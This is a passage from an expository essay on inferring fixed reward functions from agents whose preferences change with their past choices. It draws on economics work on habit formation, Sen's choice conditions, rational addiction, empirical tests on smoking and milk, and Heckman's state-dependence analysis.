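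The equivalence needs further conditions, as his own three-option example shows. Someone accustomed to A ranks the options B, A, C from best to worst. Once accustomed to B, they rank them C, B, A, and once accustomed to C, they rank them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive for every pair, yet the person moves willingly from A to B to C and back to A.

For more than two goods, von Weizsäcker excludes such cases with a condition he calls a triangle inequality. Roughly, if someone can get from x to z through y, with each step an improvement, they must also be able to get there through some mixture of x and z. He defends this as in the spirit of resistance to change, since going through y involves more change than is needed to get from x to z.

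The bread buyer suggests that the condition is a real restriction. This person's preferences are adaptive between any two combinations of purchases they could settle on. But on the way from the top row of the table to the bottom row, they buy bread and cheese in a ratio different from the one in either row. No route through mixtures of the two rows would have been an improvement at each step. Showing that someone tends to prefer what they are used to is therefore not enough to establish that a long-run utility function exists.

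### How the two results fit together

For a particular class of habits, Pollak's theorem determines whether any fixed utility function generates long-run demand. Von Weizsäcker's theorem applies to a much wider range of preferences but requires more of V, which must also show which changes the person would accept along the way. A consumer can satisfy Pollak's condition and still follow circular improving paths.

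Such a case arises in the logarithmic example when c_1 is negative. Suppose good 1 is clothes and half of last year's purchases are still wearable, so that c_1 = −½ and buying clothes one year reduces the need for them the next. Good 2 is everything else, with c_2 = 0, and the short-run weights are again equal. The same derivation gives long-run weights of 0.4 for clothes and 0.6 for everything else.

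The person chooses between 4 units of clothes with 6 of everything else and 3 units of clothes with 7.3 of everything else. With equal weights, they prefer the combination with the larger product of wearable clothes and everything else. If they bought 4 units of clothes last year, 2 are still wearable. The products are 6 × 6 = 36 and 5 × 7.3 = 36.5, so they switch to fewer clothes. A year later, only 1.5 of the old units are wearable. The products are then 5.5 × 6 = 33 and 4.5 × 7.3 = 32.85, so they switch back. V generates this person's long-run demand perfectly, but it ranks the combination with fewer clothes higher, so it fails to predict the second switch.

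If c_1 and c_2 are both zero or positive, this cannot happen. Under the current tastes of someone with such habits, buying less of a good they are used to does more harm than it does under V, and buying more brings less benefit. Any change such a person accepts therefore also raises V. The restaurant example satisfies both Pollak's condition and von Weizsäcker's, so it is an unusually favourable case for an observer.

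Von Weizsäcker's theorem also implies that, under his assumptions, compensated demand responds at least as strongly to prices in the long run as in the short run, because tastes move in the same direction as purchases. Observers can look for this in data. In his two-good model, suppose the short-run elasticity of substitution and μ, the strength of past consumption's influence, are both one half. If the relative price of a good quadruples, the consumer at first halves the quantity they buy relative to the other good, and over time cuts it to a quarter of its original level. Their long-run demand is then the same as that of someone who always spends fixed shares of income on the two goods.

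In the three-good example, by contrast, a good's own compensated effect weakens over time. At equal prices, it is −0.111 per unit of income in the short run and −0.079 in the long run. An observer who saw purchases recover in this way after a compensated price rise would have evidence against von Weizsäcker's conditions. That alone would not rule out a utility function, since the clothes buyer's response also weakens over time. To rule one out, the observer would need to vary at least two prices and compare the cross-effects.

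## Can one reward function explain its settled choices from different sets of options?

The tests of long-run demand rely on prices and incomes that vary smoothly. In reward learning, the observer more often has a short list of actions, changes which ones are available, and records the agent's settled choices from each set.

An agent that changes its own preferences may have several steady states within one set of options, as the coffee drinker does with coffee and tea. Let C(A) be all the options in the set A on which the agent could settle from some initial preference state. A reward function v explains the data if, for every set A, C(A) consists of the options in A with the highest v. Any two options in C(A) must therefore have the same v.

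### Sen's conditions

In 1971, the economist Amartya Sen studied three conditions that relate choices from different sets. Here they apply to settled choices.

Condition α requires that if an agent can settle on an option from a set, it can also settle on it from any subset that contains that option. For example, someone who can settle on tea when the options are tea, coffee and water must still be able to do so when water is removed.

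Under condition β, if an agent can settle on either of two options in a set, adding more options must leave both possible or rule out both. For example, if someone can settle on either tea or coffee, adding water can't rule out coffee while leaving tea possible.

Under condition γ, an agent that can settle on an option in each of several sets can also settle on that option in their union. For example, someone who can settle on tea when the only alternative is coffee, and when the only alternative is water, can settle on tea when all three are available.

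Dalton and Ghosal proved that the steady states of an unanticipating agent always satisfy α and γ, and that any data satisfying both could come from such an agent. They restated the result in *Self-fulfilling Mistakes* (2018). Ranking the options with a single reward function v requires α and β. Because α and β together imply γ, an agent with a fixed reward is a special case of the unanticipating agent. If an unanticipating agent's settled choices do not fit any v, they must violate β.

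The theorem assumes that the agent has at least one steady state in every set of options. Von Weizsäcker's person, who moves willingly from A to B to C and back to A, violates this assumption because they settle when any two of these options are available, but never when all three are.

### Why the theorem holds

We write a R b if option a is at least as good as option b when judged in the preference state that a produces. By the definition of a steady state, an unanticipating agent can settle on option a from a set exactly when a R b for every option b in that set.

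Removing options only removes comparisons that a has to pass, which gives α. If a passes every comparison in each of several sets, it also passes every comparison in their union, which gives γ.

The converse also holds, because any data that satisfy α and γ can be produced by the following agent. Each option produces its own preference state, in which that option is worth 1. In the state that a produces, any other option b is worth 0 if the data include a among the settled choices from {a, b}, and 2 otherwise. The agent's steady states therefore match the data for every pair. If the data include a among the settled choices from a larger set, α implies that they also include a for every pair in that set that contains a, so the agent stays with a. If the agent stays with a in a larger set, the data include a for every such pair, and γ implies that they include a for the whole set.

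This argument does not ensure that R is consistent across three options. The comparison a R b uses the state that a produces, while b R a uses the state that b produces. With a fixed reward, both hold only if a and b are equally good. Here, both may hold because choosing either option makes the agent prefer it.

Condition β rules this out. Suppose the data satisfy α and β, and that the agent can settle on a in {a, b} and on b in {b, c}. If it can settle on c in the full set {a, b, c}, then by α it can settle on either b or c in {b, c}, and by β it can settle on b in the full set too. By the same reasoning, if it can settle on b in the full set, it can also settle on a there. So whichever option it settles on in the full set, it can settle on a there, and by α it can also settle on a in {a, c}. The comparisons therefore form a consistent ranking, which an observer can turn into numbers.

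### Tea, coffee and water

In this illustration, the latest drink alone determines the preference state. The table shows what each drink is worth to an unanticipating person.

| Latest drink | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Value of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Water | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Someone used to coffee finds tea too weak but would welcome water. After drinking water, they prefer tea to either alternative.

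When only tea and coffee are available, both are steady states. Someone used to tea values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, so they stay with tea. Someone used to coffee values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, so they stay with coffee. When water is also available, only tea is a steady state, because someone used to coffee now prefers water, and someone used to water prefers tea. Adding water removes coffee from the steady states but not tea, which violates β. A single reward function would have to give tea and coffee equal reward to explain the smaller set, and give tea more reward than coffee to explain the larger one.

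Suppose a person starts out used to coffee. Offered tea and coffee, they drink coffee every day. Offered water as well, they choose water on the first day and tea on the second, then stay with tea. Adding water changes their settled choice from coffee to tea, even though they don't settle on water. No fixed reward can rank the settled choice strictly above the alternatives in both cases, because it would have to rank coffee above tea in the first and tea above coffee in the second.

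The change can also last after water is removed. If water is available for a single day, the person drinks it. The next day they compare tea at 2 with coffee at 0, choose tea, and keep choosing it. An observer who offers only tea and coffee, both before and after that day, sees the person choose coffee before and tea after.

### What the observer sees from one starting point

C(A) contains every steady state, but each run ends in only one. The table shows where the person settles from each starting point.

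| Available drinks | Starts used to tea | Starts used to coffee | Starts used to water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
| Tea, water | Tea | Tea | Tea |
| Coffee, water | Water | Water | Water |
| All three | Tea | Tea | Tea |

An observer who always starts the person on tea, or always on water, can explain every result with v(tea) = 2, v(water) = 1 and v(coffee) = 0. They would have no reason to suspect that the person's preferences change.

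If the person always starts on coffee, their settled choices form a cycle instead: coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee. A reward function can make all three choices optimal only by giving the drinks the same value, so it can't explain why the person chose one over another. With just the first and last rows, the observer could still have claimed that tea and coffee tie and that the person broke the tie differently each time.

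Dalton and Ghosal point out that cycles in choices between pairs of options are inconsistent with α and γ, and use this to distinguish their model from other accounts of imperfect choice. This is correct when the observer has all the steady states for each set of options. But an observer who records only one endpoint per set could see a cycle and wrongly reject the model. To apply the theorem, the observer needs to start the agent in different preference states for each set. It is hard to change a person's habits this way, but an observer could replace a software agent's notes before each trial.

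Noise in the agent's choices lets it leave a steady state. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann rule with noise parameter β = 1 (not Sen's condition β). When only tea and coffee are available, they repeat the previous day's drink 73 per cent of the time, and over many days they drink each equally often. When water is added, the long-run shares are about 55 per cent tea, 21 per cent coffee and 25 per cent water.

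With a fixed reward, the Boltzmann rule keeps the odds of tea against coffee the same whether or not water is available. Here the odds change from 1 to about 2.6. An observer who fits a reward to each set separately finds equal rewards for tea and coffee in the first set and rewards that differ by about 0.97 in the second.

These long-run shares do not depend on the starting point, but the observer may need a long time to see them. If the noise parameter is 5 and only tea and coffee are available, the person switches drinks on average once every 150 days. Over a few weeks, most people like this would look settled on whichever drink they started with.

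### When the preference state is an expectation

The same theorem appears in research on people who judge outcomes against what they expected. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory, a choice is a "personal equilibrium" if someone who expects to make it still prefers it when the time comes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, studied what choices can reveal about such people. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, draws on Sen's theorem to show that α and γ characterise personal equilibria exactly.

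Freeman gives an example with three prospects.

- The safe prospect pays $1,000 for certain.
- The simple gamble pays $0 or $2,900 with equal probability.
- The wide gamble pays $0 with probability one half, and $2,000 or $4,100 with probability one quarter each.

The person values a prospect at its average payout, plus average gains and minus three times average losses relative to what they expected.

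Both the safe $1,000 and the simple gamble are personal equilibria, because a person who expects either one prefers to keep it. Someone who expects the safe $1,000 values it at 1,000 and the gamble at 900. The 900 is the gamble's average payoff of 1,450, minus 1,500 for the half chance of a 1,000 loss, plus 950 for the half chance of a 1,900 gain. Someone who expects the gamble values it at 0 and the safe prospect at −1,350.

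Adding the wide gamble removes one of the two equilibria and leaves the other, which violates β. Someone who expects the safe $1,000 values the wide gamble at 1,050, so they give up the safe prospect. Someone who expects the simple gamble values it at 0 and the wide gamble at −75, so they keep the simple gamble. Freeman describes the weight on losses as broadly within the range that experiments imply, which suggests that violations do not require contrived preferences.

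The theorem also excludes some familiar behaviour, such as the attraction effect, which has been documented in many experiments. A person chooses x over y and x over z, but chooses y from all three because z makes the similar but better y look attractive. This violates γ, which requires that x, having been chosen from both pairs, also be chosen from the full set.

These restrictions come from the assumption that the agent's own choice determines its preference state. Freeman shows that if an observer can assign any state to any set of options, they can explain all possible data by supposing that each set puts the agent in a state that favours whatever the agent chose from it. An explanation based on changing preferences is therefore testable only if it includes an update rule.

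### How many preference states do the choices reveal?

If settled choices satisfy α and γ but not β, a single preference state cannot explain them, because an agent with one ranking of the options would make choices that satisfy β. Dalton and Ghosal show that the number of states needed lies between two and the number of options. An explanation never needs more states than options, because a steady state depends only on how the agent ranks the options in the state that its own choice produces.

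Two states are enough to produce the tea drinker's pattern of settled choices, although their paper concludes that a case with the same pattern requires three. Suppose tea and water both produce a state in which the person ranks tea first, water second and coffee third, and coffee produces a state in which they rank water first, coffee second and tea third. Every set then has the same steady states as before. The paper's argument for three states omits the possibility that tea and water lead to the same state. An earlier version by Dalton and Ghosal claims only that the data require at least two states, which is correct.

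The order of choices can distinguish between explanations that predict the same settled choices. Suppose the person is used to tea, but only coffee and water are now available. With the original three states, they choose coffee on the first day and water after that, whereas with two states they choose water from the first day.

The lower bound also depends on requiring a consistent ranking within each state. Without this requirement, one fixed pattern of comparisons explains the tea drinker's choices, with tea better than water, water better than coffee, and tea and coffee tied. No reward function can represent this pattern, because one that put tea above water and water above coffee would also put tea above coffee. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) reports that α and γ characterise the choices that a fixed pattern of comparisons can explain, whether or not the pattern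 is consistent.

An agent with fixed tastes can also violate β. Someone who likes sweeter tea may notice only differences of two grams of sugar or more. They accept either cup when offered one and two grams, or two and three grams. Offered all three, they accept the cups with two and three grams but reject the one with one gram, because it is noticeably less sweet than the cup with three. Failing to notice small differences does not explain the tea drinker's choices among tea, water and coffee. If tea is noticeably better than water, and water noticeably better than coffee, the difference between tea and coffee should be even easier to notice.

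Social norms can lead people to violate α. A guest who likes cake but never takes the largest slice will choose the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but the medium slice when a large one is also available. Suzumura (2008) describes a widespread perception, dating from Sen's 1993 criticism of such consistency conditions, that the standard approach has difficulty with such norms. An observer who sees α fail in complete sets of settled choices can rule out the unanticipating agent of Dalton and Ghosal's theorem, but not an agent with fixed tastes who follows a norm.

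Satisfying α and β does not show that preferences are fixed either. With only two options, there is no larger set on which to test β. A reward function that values coffee and tea equally therefore fits the coffee drinker's two steady states perfectly, although the drinker is not indifferent in either.

### Tasks with many steps

In most reward-learning problems, an action also changes the situation in which the agent next acts, and the observer may vary the environment by changing the outcomes of actions. Neither Dalton and Ghosal nor Freeman proves a comparable theorem for such sequential problems.

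Their result does apply if each complete plan counts as one option. For example, someone who chooses tea or coffee in the morning and again in the afternoon has four possible plans for the day. If the person's preferences change only overnight, and environments differ only in which plans are available, α and γ characterise the plans the person can settle on. If the data also satisfy β, a ranking of plans explains the person's settled choices.

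That ranking may still not come from a reward for each action. Suppose the person ranks both tea all day and coffee all day above either mixed plan. If each drink at each time of day has a fixed reward, the two unmixed plans must have the same combined total as the two mixed plans, because each pair contains tea and coffee in the morning and tea and coffee in the afternoon. The unmixed plans therefore cannot both be better than both mixed ones. A theorem for sequential tasks would therefore need a further condition that allows a plan's value to be divided into rewards for its steps.

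Preferences can also change partway through a plan. Someone who intends to have tea and then coffee may no longer want the coffee after drinking the tea, so the plans they can carry out depend on their preferences as well as on the environment. When the observer changes what an action leads to, the same sequence of actions has different results, so it is no longer the same option in a different set, which is the comparison Sen's conditions require.

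In the preprint *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, Pramanik (2026) studies random choice in continuous time when behaviour affects later preferences. Pramanik claims that no dynamic random utility model, in which tastes may vary over time but choices do not affect them, can produce data showing such feedback. However, the feedback works through the distribution of preferences that an outside analyst infers from observed behaviour. In one example, investors infer market sentiment from trading, which changes their later preferences. The result therefore does not settle when one fixed reward can explain, across different environments, an agent whose own actions change its preferences.

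## What changes if the agent foresees how its preferences will change?

Most of the agents so far ignore how their actions affect their preferences. Dalton and Ghosal's example of a drinker, for whom alcohol adds 1 to the payoff and inebriation subtracts 2, shows how much this matters. The table gives the payoff from each combination.

| | Inebriated | Sober |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | −1 | 1 |
| Does not drink | −2 | 0 |

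A drinker who doesn't foresee how their preferences will change compares entries within a column and ends up at −1, while a drinker who foresees the change compares only the top-left and bottom-right entries and abstains.

Suppose an observer sees someone abstain but doesn't know the payoffs. If the person is unanticipating, they must dislike alcohol itself. If they are anticipating, they may enjoy it, as long as they enjoy it less than they mind being drunk. An observer who wrongly assumes the person is unanticipating will conclude that alcohol has negative value for them, when its value is 1.

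Foresight doesn't change the choices of an agent who cares little about the future. If the harm came a day later, as a hangover does, drinking would bring a reward of 1 today and −2 tomorrow. Someone who gives tomorrow less than half the weight of today would drink even if they foresaw the hangover. Their choices would look the same as those of someone who didn't know that drinking causes hangovers.

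### The habit as part of the situation

For an anticipating agent, the preference state h is like a bank balance or any other part of the situation that actions can change. The agent picks the action that maximises

Q(a; h) = u(a; h) + δ · V(f(h, a))

The discount factor δ is the weight on the next period relative to this one, and V is the highest total the agent can obtain from the next state onwards. The function u is a fixed reward over pairs of actions and preference states, and it exists by construction, whatever the agent's habits.

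A fixed reward over actions alone is a stronger requirement. Dalton and Ghosal's anticipating agent meets it because the preference state in their model adjusts at once. Each action therefore has a single payoff, its value in the state it produces, regardless of the agent's starting state. With this kind of foresight, the person whose settled choices among tea, coffee and water fitted no fixed reward would have v(tea) = 2, v(coffee) = 1 and v(water) = 1, and would choose tea whenever it was available.

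The result can fail when habits take time to build. The coffee drinker from the first section, who needs several cups to acquire the taste, ends up with coffee from either starting point only if δ is above two-thirds. Below that, both drinks remain steady states, even though the person foresees the whole process.

The equation also shows why foresight is hard to detect. An unanticipating agent whose momentary reward was Q(a; h) would make the same choices as the anticipating agent. To tell them apart, an observer has to find something that changes the agent's future without changing its present payoffs, such as news that a price will rise next year.

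### One steady action, two rewards

A numerical illustration shows how large the resulting error can be. Let a be the amount of a habit-forming good that an agent consumes in each period, h the amount it consumed in the period before, and

u = αa − a²/2 + 0.25ah − 0.25h²

Here α measures how much the agent likes the good apart from any habit. Past consumption makes the good more desirable (the term 0.25ah) but also does harm (the term −0.25h²).

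An agent that doesn't foresee how its preferences will change increases a until any further increase would no longer raise its present utility, which happens when α − a + 0.25h = 0. At a steady state, h equals a, so a = α/0.75.

An anticipating agent also considers how a slightly higher a today will affect its utility in the next period. At a steady state, the stronger desire adds 0.25a per unit and the harm subtracts 0.5a, for a net loss of 0.25a. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loss counts as 0.225a today. The condition becomes α − 0.75a − 0.225a = 0, so a = α/0.975.

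Suppose the observer sees a steady action of 1.333. If the agent is unanticipating, α is 1. If it is anticipating, α is 1.3, because it must like the good more to consume the same amount despite the future harm. For a general discount factor, α = 1 + δ/3, so an observer who doesn't know δ can infer only that α lies between 1 and 1.333. The two readings also differ in how much the agent overconsumes. The constant amount that gives the highest utility is α, so an agent with α = 1 consumes a third more than that, and an agent with α = 1.3 only about 3 per cent more.

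Watching the agent approach its steady state helps only if the observer already knows how strong the habit is. An unanticipating agent with the utility function 1.3a − 0.593a² + 0.210ah makes the same choices as the anticipating one, in every period and from every starting point. The two also respond identically to a price rise if the rise is a surprise and the anticipating agent expects it to last.

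The two agents respond differently to a price rise announced in advance. The table shows what each does if both learn, one period ahead, that a permanent rise will lower the value of each unit by 0.1.

| Period | Anticipating agent | Unanticipating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Announcement | 1.320 | 1.333 |
| Price rises | 1.247 | 1.249 |
| One period later | 1.234 | 1.234 |
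| Eventually | 1.231 | 1.231 |

The anticipating agent cuts down before it has to pay more, because it knows that it will consume less in the next period, which makes a habit less useful to it. But this early cut is only about 13 per cent of the eventual fall, so an observer with noisy data could easily miss it. The difference between the agents would be clearer if both suddenly learnt that the present period was their last. The anticipating agent would then stop accounting for future harm and consume 1.633, while the other would stay at 1.333.

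### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) applied this kind of model to addiction and argued that even strong addictions usually involve "forward-looking maximization with stable preferences". In their model, a person's utility depends on present consumption and on a stock of past consumption, which grows when the person consumes and fades at a constant rate. The person treats the full price of a cigarette as its shop price plus the money value of its future harm.

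Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead them to consume more of it later. Economists call this property adjacent complementarity. It is not enough that past consumption makes the good more desirable, because a larger stock can also make each further addition more harmful. The desire has to outweigh the harm. Let g be the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more, and k the rate at which the damage from a further unit of stock grows as the stock grows. If r is the rate at which the person discounts the future and d the rate at which the stock fades, the condition is

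(r + 2d) · g > k

With illustrative values of g = 0.25, k = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the left side of the condition is 0.46 for someone with r = 0.05 and 0.53 for someone with r = 0.3, so only the second person is potentially addicted. Impatience and fast-fading effects both make addiction more likely, because they make future harm count for less. For someone who ignores the future entirely, the condition reduces to g being positive. Becker and Murphy add that a short remaining life works like impatience, so old people should be more prone to addiction, other things being equal.

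If the complementarity is strong enough, a steady state becomes unstable. A person slightly above it consumes more and more, and a person slightly below it drifts towards abstinence, much as the coffee drinker does on either side of h = ½. There may also be a stable steady state at a higher level, where the growth stops. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why cigarette and cocaine consumption tends to cluster around two levels, almost none and a lot. They also use it to explain how a temporary event, such as stress during the Vietnam War, can leave a soldier permanently addicted.

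Two people with the same utility function, wealth and prices can settle on very different amounts of a drug because their histories differ, even if both planned their whole lives with perfect foresight. An observer who infers a reward function from settled consumption alone will wrongly conclude that one of them likes the drug much more.

The theory's distinctive prediction, shown in the table above, is that people cut down on an addictive good when they expect its price to rise. Becker and Murphy call this a major way to distinguish rational addiction from the habits in Pollak's and von Weizsäcker's models, in which people don't foresee how their preferences will change. They had no direct test of it in this paper, but pointed to the response to the 1964 US Surgeon General's report on smoking. One estimate they cite is that the report had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per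 cent after 11 years. They say this blatantly contradicts the view that most smokers are myopic. It does suggest that many smokers cared about their future health, but they could have responded to the risk of lung disease without foreseeing their own cravings.

### Cigarettes and milk

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested the prediction by checking whether lower past and future prices raise present smoking. Their results tended to support it. Smoking also responded almost twice as strongly to price in the long run as in the short run. Habits alone would produce that difference, so the evidence for foresight has to come from how present smoking responds to future prices.

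Their method relates this year's consumption to this year's price and to consumption in the years before and after. The quadratic example shows the idea. Setting the price aside, the anticipating agent's choices satisfy

a_t = 0.897 + 0.172 · a_(t−1) + 0.155 · a_(t+1)

The coefficient on the following period is positive because the agent plans ahead. It would be zero if the agent ignored the future. Dividing it by the coefficient on the preceding period gives the discount factor, 0.9.

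However, next year's consumption can help to predict this year's for reasons unrelated to planning. Suppose that nobody looks ahead, and that each year's consumption is nine-tenths of the previous year's plus a random shock. The best prediction of one year's consumption from the years before and after it then gives each of those years a coefficient of about 0.5. An observer who assumed that people plan ahead would infer from these coefficients a discount factor of 1, which means caring about next year as much as this one.

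Economists try to avoid this mistake by using only the variation in neighbouring years' consumption that prices can explain. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) showed that this is often not enough. They applied the standard method to annual Canadian totals for milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive, with milk more addictive than cigarettes. In simulations, such false results were likely if consumption changed slowly from year to year, or if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

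*Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2020) reanalysed the same data, replacing next year's consumption with next year's price in the equation. In their model, if people have foresight, next year's price affects how much they consume now. A negative effect means that people cut down before a price rise, and a positive one is consistent with stocking up.

| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price | Standard error of the price effect |
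|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but the effect of next year's price is clearly different from zero only for cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi conclude that smokers look ahead and that buyers of the other three goods do not.

The result for cigarettes is what Becker and Murphy predicted. The conclusion about milk is weaker than it sounds. The estimated price effect is twice as large as for cigarettes, and it fails the test only because the estimate is so imprecise. The simulations supporting the new method use series of 500 periods, but the Canadian data cover at most about 45 years. The equation also uses the following year's actual price, which may not be the price people expected.

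### Tests that do not assume a formula

These tests all assume a particular mathematical form for utility, so a test may fail because that form is wrong rather than the theory. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) derives a test that assumes only that utility is smooth and concave (roughly, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before).

The test splits the price of a habit-forming good into what the person would pay for its immediate effect and what they would pay for its effect on the next period, which is negative if the habit is harmful. For someone who plans ahead, the two amounts must add up to the price. In the quadratic example, where the good is free, the anticipating agent values a little more of it at 0.3 per unit for its immediate effect and at −0.3 for its later one.

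The observer sees only the total, so the test searches for a split and a discount rate under which a single utility function could have produced all the purchases. For a given discount rate, this is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly. If no split works at any discount rate, the purchases do not fit the model.

Crawford applied the test to a panel of households and found that allowing for habits considerably improved the fit over a model in which past consumption does not affect tastes. He warns that passing the test does not show that the model is right. Some households passed under at least three different economic models. If people make weekly buying decisions but the data are totals over longer periods, the totals will be smooth, which can look like habit.

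Crawford's test covers habits that depend on a fixed number of past periods. Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, extended the approach to Becker and Murphy's stock model, in which the effect of every past cigarette fades gradually but never quite disappears. They tested each household in a Spanish budget survey separately, allowing tastes to differ between households. The stock model had higher predictive success than both the shorter-memory version and the model without habits. Predictive success is higher when more households pass the test, and lower when arbitrary purchases would often have passed too.

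These results are better evidence for habits than for foresight. All three models in Demuynck and Verriest's comparison assume that consumers plan ahead and know future prices, and Crawford left tests of unanticipated habits for later work. A household that formed habits without noticing might still fit the stock model better than a model without habits, because the stock model lets past consumption affect current choices.

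### Foreseeing a preference and resisting it

The agents discussed so far that anticipate their future preferences also accept them. They add up the payoffs they will experience later, including any from tastes they have yet to acquire. An agent may instead foresee a change in its preferences and try to prevent it from affecting what it does. For example, a person who wants to read this evening may leave their phone in another room because they know that a glance at it will make them want to keep scrolling.

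Economists call a person who foresees changes in their own preferences sophisticated. A naive person plans to read, brings a phone along, and scrolls instead. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies what an observer can learn about such people from their actions alone. The observer can't see abandoned plans, so someone who planned to read but scrolled instead looks the same as someone who wanted to scroll all along.

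They also show that a test can be far too lenient here. In one example, a consumer spends a budget over three periods and, in each, gives extra weight to the present. An existing test checks whether purchases satisfy the equations that a sophisticated consumer of this kind would satisfy at the margin. If prices in the three periods are 6, 2 and 1, any purchases pass the test as long as the consumer buys something in each period. Satisfying the corresponding equations guarantees that purchases are optimal for a consumer with ordinary discounting, but not for the sophisticated consumer, who has to choose a best response to their own later behaviour.

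Echenique and Tserenjigmid derive tests that separate naive from sophisticated agents, but these require choices from several budgets, which are easier to obtain in a laboratory than from a household survey. Field researchers usually look for people who pay or make an effort to restrict their own future options. Becker and Murphy's addict has no reason to restrict future options, because the addict's present plan already includes everything they will do later.

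### Announcing a change in advance

Researchers can also test for foresight by randomly choosing who learns about a future change. This avoids the problem with the cigarette and milk data, where nobody knows what buyers expected.

*Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people anticipate forming habits, using handwashing in rural West Bengal, India. Households received soap dispensers with sensors that recorded the time of each use. Some households received reports on how often they washed, and some also earned rewards for washing daily. Both measures increased handwashing, and the increase persisted after they ended, which suggests that a habit had formed. Some households knew in advance that monitoring would start at a later date. They washed more even before it began, as people would if they were building a habit they expected to need.

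An observer who assumed that these households ignored the future would therefore overestimate how much they liked washing their hands, because they washed partly to make later washing easier. The announcement may also have worked more simply, by reminding people about handwashing or suggesting that it was important.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, found the opposite for phones. They offered some of about 2,000 American adults $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of social media and similar apps over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payment lasted and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after it ended, so these apps are habit-forming too. Participants knew about the payment three weeks before it started. Someone who understood the habit would have begun to cut down at once, to make the paid period easier.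 Participants showed little sign of doing this, and the researchers concluded that people largely overlook habit formation when deciding how much to use their phones.

The same experiment let some participants limit their future screen time. They did so, and their use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day. So people who paid little attention to how today's use would affect tomorrow's still expected to use their phones more than they would like, and acted to prevent it. Neither the unanticipating agent nor Becker and Murphy's addict behaves like this.

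To an observer, the phone users resemble the agent with α = 1 in the quadratic example. An observer who assumed that they had foresight would infer that they liked the apps enough to accept the habit, when most of them had hardly considered it. For a beneficial habit, the same mistaken assumption would lead the observer to attribute part of people's behaviour to investment in the habit, and so to underestimate how much they enjoyed the activity itself.

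## How can an observer tell changing preferences from fixed tastes or from learning?

In the phone experiment, the researchers could see that the apps were habit-forming because they had paid some people, but not others, to cut down. Most observers have only a record of what people chose. If those who chose coffee yesterday are more likely to choose it today, yesterday's cup may have strengthened their taste for it. But they may also have always liked coffee, or still be finding out whether they do.

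### True and spurious dependence on past choices

Economists encountered this problem in employment records, where people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished two explanations. Under true state dependence, the experience itself changes a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so an otherwise identical person who hadn't had it would behave differently afterwards. Under spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting ways that the observer hasn't measured, and past experience only indicates which kind of person someone is. A temporary job programme can lower unemployment for years if unemployment itself damages people's prospects, but otherwise the benefit ends with the programme.

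Suppose that half of a population picks option A 90 per cent of the time, the other half picks it 10 per cent of the time, and no one's preferences ever change. Nine-tenths of those who pick A in the first round belong to the half that favours it, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them pick A again. Among those who pick B first, only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent pick A next. The share picking A rises to 89 per cent after two picks of A in a row and 90 per cent after three, which looks like a habit getting stronger.

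An observer who applied the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would conclude that picking either option makes it worth 1.5 units more than the other. In fact, half the people always value A 2.2 units more than B, and the other half always value it 2.2 units less.

Two rounds of choices cannot expose this mistake, but a third can. A population of identical people might toss a coin in the first round and then repeat their latest choice 82 per cent of the time. In both populations, 41 per cent of people would pick A twice, 41 per cent would pick B twice, and 18 per cent would switch.

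| Last two choices | Picks A next, if tastes are fixed but differ | Picks A next, if people are identical but form habits |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 89% | 82% |
| B, then A | 50% | 82% |
| A, then B | 50% | 18% |
| B, then B | 11% | 18% |

Someone who has picked each option once is equally likely to belong to either half if tastes are fixed, regardless of the order of the picks. With this kind of habit, only the latest choice matters.

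Heckman recommends following the same people over time and allowing each person a separate baseline when estimating the effect of past choices. Without the baselines, the estimate includes lasting differences between people. But separate baselines require long records, because with short ones the method makes habits look weaker than they are. For example, if many people each toss a fair coin three times and an observer calculates how often heads followed heads for each person, these shares average 42 per cent rather than 50.

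Some habits are undetectable even in long records. Heckman represents each person's tendencies by an urn of red and black balls, from which the person draws one, notes its colour and puts it back. Suppose that everyone starts with one ball of each colour and adds another ball of whichever colour they draw. The probability of any particular sequence of r reds and b blacks is then

r! · b! / (r + b + 1)!

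The same formula holds for people whose urns never change, if the proportion of red balls is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. In both cases, someone who has drawn red once will draw it again with probability 2/3, and after two reds the probability is 3/4. No amount of watching can separate the two. (In Heckman's own version of the habit, only red draws add balls. The probability of red then rises over time, which a long record would reveal.)

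Tastes may also drift for reasons unrelated to past choices. If someone likes coffee more in winter, this week's choice helps predict next week's, and a separate baseline for each person doesn't remove the connection. Heckman found that married women's unmeasured reasons for working or not working also changed gradually. After he allowed for this, past employment still had an important effect on whether women beyond their childbearing years worked, but only a weak effect for younger women. Estimates with poorer controls greatly overstated the effect.

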